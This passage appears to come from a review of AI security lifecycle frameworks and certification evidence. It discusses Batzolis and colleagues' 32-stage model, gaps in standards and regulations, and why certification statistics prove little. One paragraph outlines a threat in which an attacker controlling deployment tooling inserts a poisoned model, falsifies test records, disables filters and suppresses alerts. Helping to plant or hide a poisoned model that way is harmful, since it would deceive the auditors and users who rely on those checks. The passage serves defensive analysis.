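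Batzolis and colleagues start a new stage wherever the possible attackers, the exposed material or the means of access change significantly. This gives 32 stages in four layers: data, model, distribution and application. The frameworks they reviewed did not treat 13 of these as separate stages, including model signing, updates, permission control for agents, and decommissioning. A few frameworks cover decommissioning but do not analyse it as its own stage.

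EN 304 223 is credited with covering the lifecycle from end to end, but at the level of policy. TS 104 033 has a similar weakness. Its recovery service treats training as a single procedure, and its detection service does the same for inference, so an operator has to work out which threats belong to each step. RAND's four phases are also too broad to show this.

The paper also warns that an attacker who controls the tools that automate deployment could introduce a poisoned model, alter the test records so that it appears to pass, turn off the filters and suppress the alerts. An auditor who examined testing, filtering and monitoring separately might find each one sound even though all three depend on the same compromised system.

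Batzolis and colleagues also mapped NIST's AI risk framework, the EU AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001 to their stages. Ten of the 11 provisions on data and model development shape decisions, such as which data to use, while all 22 provisions on later stages require evidence, such as documents, logs and reports. An organisation could therefore choose its training data poorly, with no outside check, and still produce every document required at release.

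The pattern is plausible, but the paper overstates it by describing enforcement as absent in the early stages, where its own table places binding EU rules on data governance and adversarial testing. The mapping also depends on its creators' judgement, as they acknowledge, and they have not yet tested the model against a systematic collection of attacks. With its operational and governance categories, the model has 53 units to assess, which is a lot for a small operator. The paper suggests starting with the four layers and adding stages as the organisation's security improves.

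### Conformity and the number of incidents

Evidence from ordinary computer systems suggests certified organisations have fewer problems. The British government reports that organisations with Cyber Essentials, a certificate for basic security measures, make 92% fewer insurance claims than those without it. HITRUST reported that 99.4% of its certified environments had no reported breach in 2024.

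Neither figure shows how much of the difference the certificate caused, because organisations that seek certification may already have careful managers and newer equipment. HITRUST's figure also lacks a comparison with similar uncertified organisations, and it counts only breaches that organisations discovered and reported. An operator with poor monitoring could therefore look safer than one that finds every intrusion.

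The results may not apply to large-model platforms either. Basic measures work well against attackers who try the same known weakness on thousands of companies, but someone who wants a particular model's weights will keep looking for another way in. TS 104 033 has also existed only since May 2026, too short a time to compare incident rates on platforms that conform to it with those that don't.

A useful comparison would follow similar operators before and after they adopted a standard and count the same kinds of incident at each. It would also need staged attacks to measure how many intrusions each operator detects, because better detection can raise the number of reported incidents even as security improves. For example, an operator that cut intrusions from ten a year to six, but detected five instead of two, would report more incidents despite being safer.
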